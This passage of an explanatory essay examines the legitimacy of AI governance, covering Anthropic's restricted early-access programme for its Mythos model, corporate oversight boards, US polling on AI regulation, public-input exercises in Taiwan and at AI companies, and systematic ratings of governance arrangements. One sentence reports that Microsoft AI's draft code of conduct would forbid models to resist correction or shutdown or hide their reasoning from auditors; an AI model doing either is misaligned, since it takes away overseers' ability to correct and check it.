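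**Early access to Mythos.** In April 2026 Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from general release because of the model's hacking ability, and let selected organisations use it to secure their software. The programme, Project Glasswing, has a good claim to output legitimacy, since it gave defenders a head start on attackers. It does poorly on the other tests. Anthropic chose the participants and answered for the choice mainly to its board and investors. A hospital or small software firm that was left out had no independent body to appeal to. Officials had some informal influence, as the withdrawal of a South Korean company's access showed. The government's list of trusted partners has the same weakness, although voters can at least remove the president in charge of it.

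Some companies have copied public institutions. Meta's Oversight Board, for example, hears appeals against decisions to remove posts and publishes its reasons. Abiri accepts that such bodies make decisions less arbitrary, but argues that they can justify only how a company uses its power, not why it should have that power. The September 2026 accord has the same limit, because the board committees it requires report to nobody outside the company.

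### What surveys show

Americans want rules for AI but doubt that their government will make good ones. In spring 2025 Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, asked 3,128 US adults whether they preferred to keep rules for AI safety and data security, even if AI developed more slowly, or to develop AI as quickly as possible, even if that meant fewer rules. Eighty per cent chose the rules and 9 per cent chose speed. The question did not mention any personal drawback, such as a higher price or a longer wait for a useful medical tool, so the result probably overstates how firmly people hold this view.

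The Pew Research Center surveyed 5,410 US adults in August 2024 and published the results in April 2025. Fifty-eight per cent worried more that the government would not go far enough in regulating AI, and 21 per cent worried more that it would go too far. Sixty-two per cent had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively. By July 2026 Pew put that share at about 67 per cent, according to a column by the management scholar Gautam Mukunda in The Korea Times.

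The wording of a survey question affects how much trust people report. In another survey, in spring 2025, Pew asked roughly 3,600 Americans whether they trusted their country to regulate AI effectively, and 44 per cent expressed trust while 47 per cent expressed distrust. People may feel better about "the United States" than about "the government", so a single number is weak evidence of how much trust exists.

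Two other, less detailed polls had similar results. CBS News reported in September 2026 that nearly two-thirds of Americans thought US policy would probably not ensure appropriate uses of AI. Mukunda also cites Johns Hopkins University researchers who found that even people who use AI daily and like it want regulation.

These survey answers measure public acceptance, not whether a particular order is justified. They also do not settle who should regulate, since someone who distrusts the government might want an independent agency, stricter state laws or a different president. But they weaken the common claims that popular products give a company the public's permission to regulate itself and that demand for regulation means confidence in officials.

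### Letting the public help write the rules

Governments and companies have tried asking people directly. In 2024 Taiwan's digital ministry texted 200,000 randomly chosen people, inviting them to discuss scam advertisements that used AI to imitate celebrities. It selected 447 volunteers to resemble the population and put them in online groups of about ten. They favoured making platforms verify advertisers and bear responsibility for scams, and a law passed that July included similar duties. The government already wanted to act against the scams, so the assembly may have influenced the details more than the decision to legislate.

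In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked about 1,000 Americans to help write principles for a chatbot. The organisers chose participants to reflect the country by age, sex, income and region. Participants proposed 1,127 statements and voted on one another's. The resulting principles overlapped by about half with Anthropic's own, and put more emphasis on impartiality and accessibility. Researchers trained one small model on the public's principles and another on the company's. The two were about equally capable, and the model trained on the public's principles showed less social bias in tests. Anthropic later added a principle on accessibility for people with disabilities to the rules for its commercial models, but did not replace those rules with the public's.

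In 2025 OpenAI surveyed more than 1,000 people in several countries about how its models should answer sensitive questions, and compared their views with its own rules. The views mostly matched the rules, and where they differed, the company adopted some of the changes the responses implied and declined others. In September 2026 Microsoft AI published a draft code of conduct for its models and opened it to comments for six weeks. The draft would forbid models to resist correction or shutdown, or to hide their reasoning from human auditors. Anyone could comment, so participants were self-selected, which favored people with time or a professional interest.

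Random selection gives ordinary people a better chance of being heard than an open call for comments does. But in each company exercise, the company set the question and decided which answers to use. Participants discussed how a model should behave but had no vote on whether to release it or who should get it first. A company that wanted to share that power could promise in advance to follow the participants' decision, or to publish its reasons for rejecting it. A legislature could go further and write the results into law, as Taiwan's did.

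### Rating the arrangements

Several researchers tried in 2026 to compare AI governance arrangements systematically. One of them, Rost, graded six arrangements on a four-level scale from strong to failing, using six criteria: accountability, legitimacy, the ability to correct mistakes, protection from arbitrary power, the allocation of decisions to the right level of government, and resilience. Rost counted a grade of "strained" or "failing" as a weakness. US medical-device regulation had one weakness, the EU AI Act had three, the UK's AI Security Institute had four, and companies' voluntary commitments had six, including four failing grades.

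Rost lists three of the 36 grades as borderline, meaning a second rater could reasonably reverse them. Two of them concern the EU AI Act. If both fell from "adequate" to "strained", the Act would have five weaknesses and look worse than the British institute, which cannot compel companies to do anything. If the grades are instead scored from 3 for strong to 0 for failing, the EU leads the British institute 9 to 7, and the two changes would leave them tied at 7. The best and worst arrangements keep their places either way, so those ratings deserve more confidence than the order in the middle.

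A legitimacy rating depends as much on the theory behind it as on the evidence. Rost judges legitimacy by whether an arrangement gives reasons that the people subject to it could reasonably accept. Rost calls the EU AI Act the most democratically authorised AI regulation in the world but rates it only "strained", partly because private standards bodies fill in its details. A rater who gave more weight to input legitimacy would probably rate it higher.

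Using a machine as the rater does not remove these choices. *Why AI Governance Frameworks Are Hard to Adopt* (2026) tested NIST's risk-management framework, with a language model scoring each response against a fixed rubric. One measure was the lowest of four scores, so a response with three 4s and a 1 would get 1, although its average is 3.25. Using the minimum makes sense if every part is essential, but the researchers made that choice when they wrote the rubric.

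*Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) also uses six dimensions, but they mainly describe readiness, such as whether a country has regulators, testing capacity and a way to respond to incidents. A well-equipped government that ignored its citizens could score well on most of them and still do badly on Rost's legitimacy test. Such ratings are most useful when readers check the individual grades and the evidence for each, as Rost's appendix allows, and decide for themselves how much each dimension should count.
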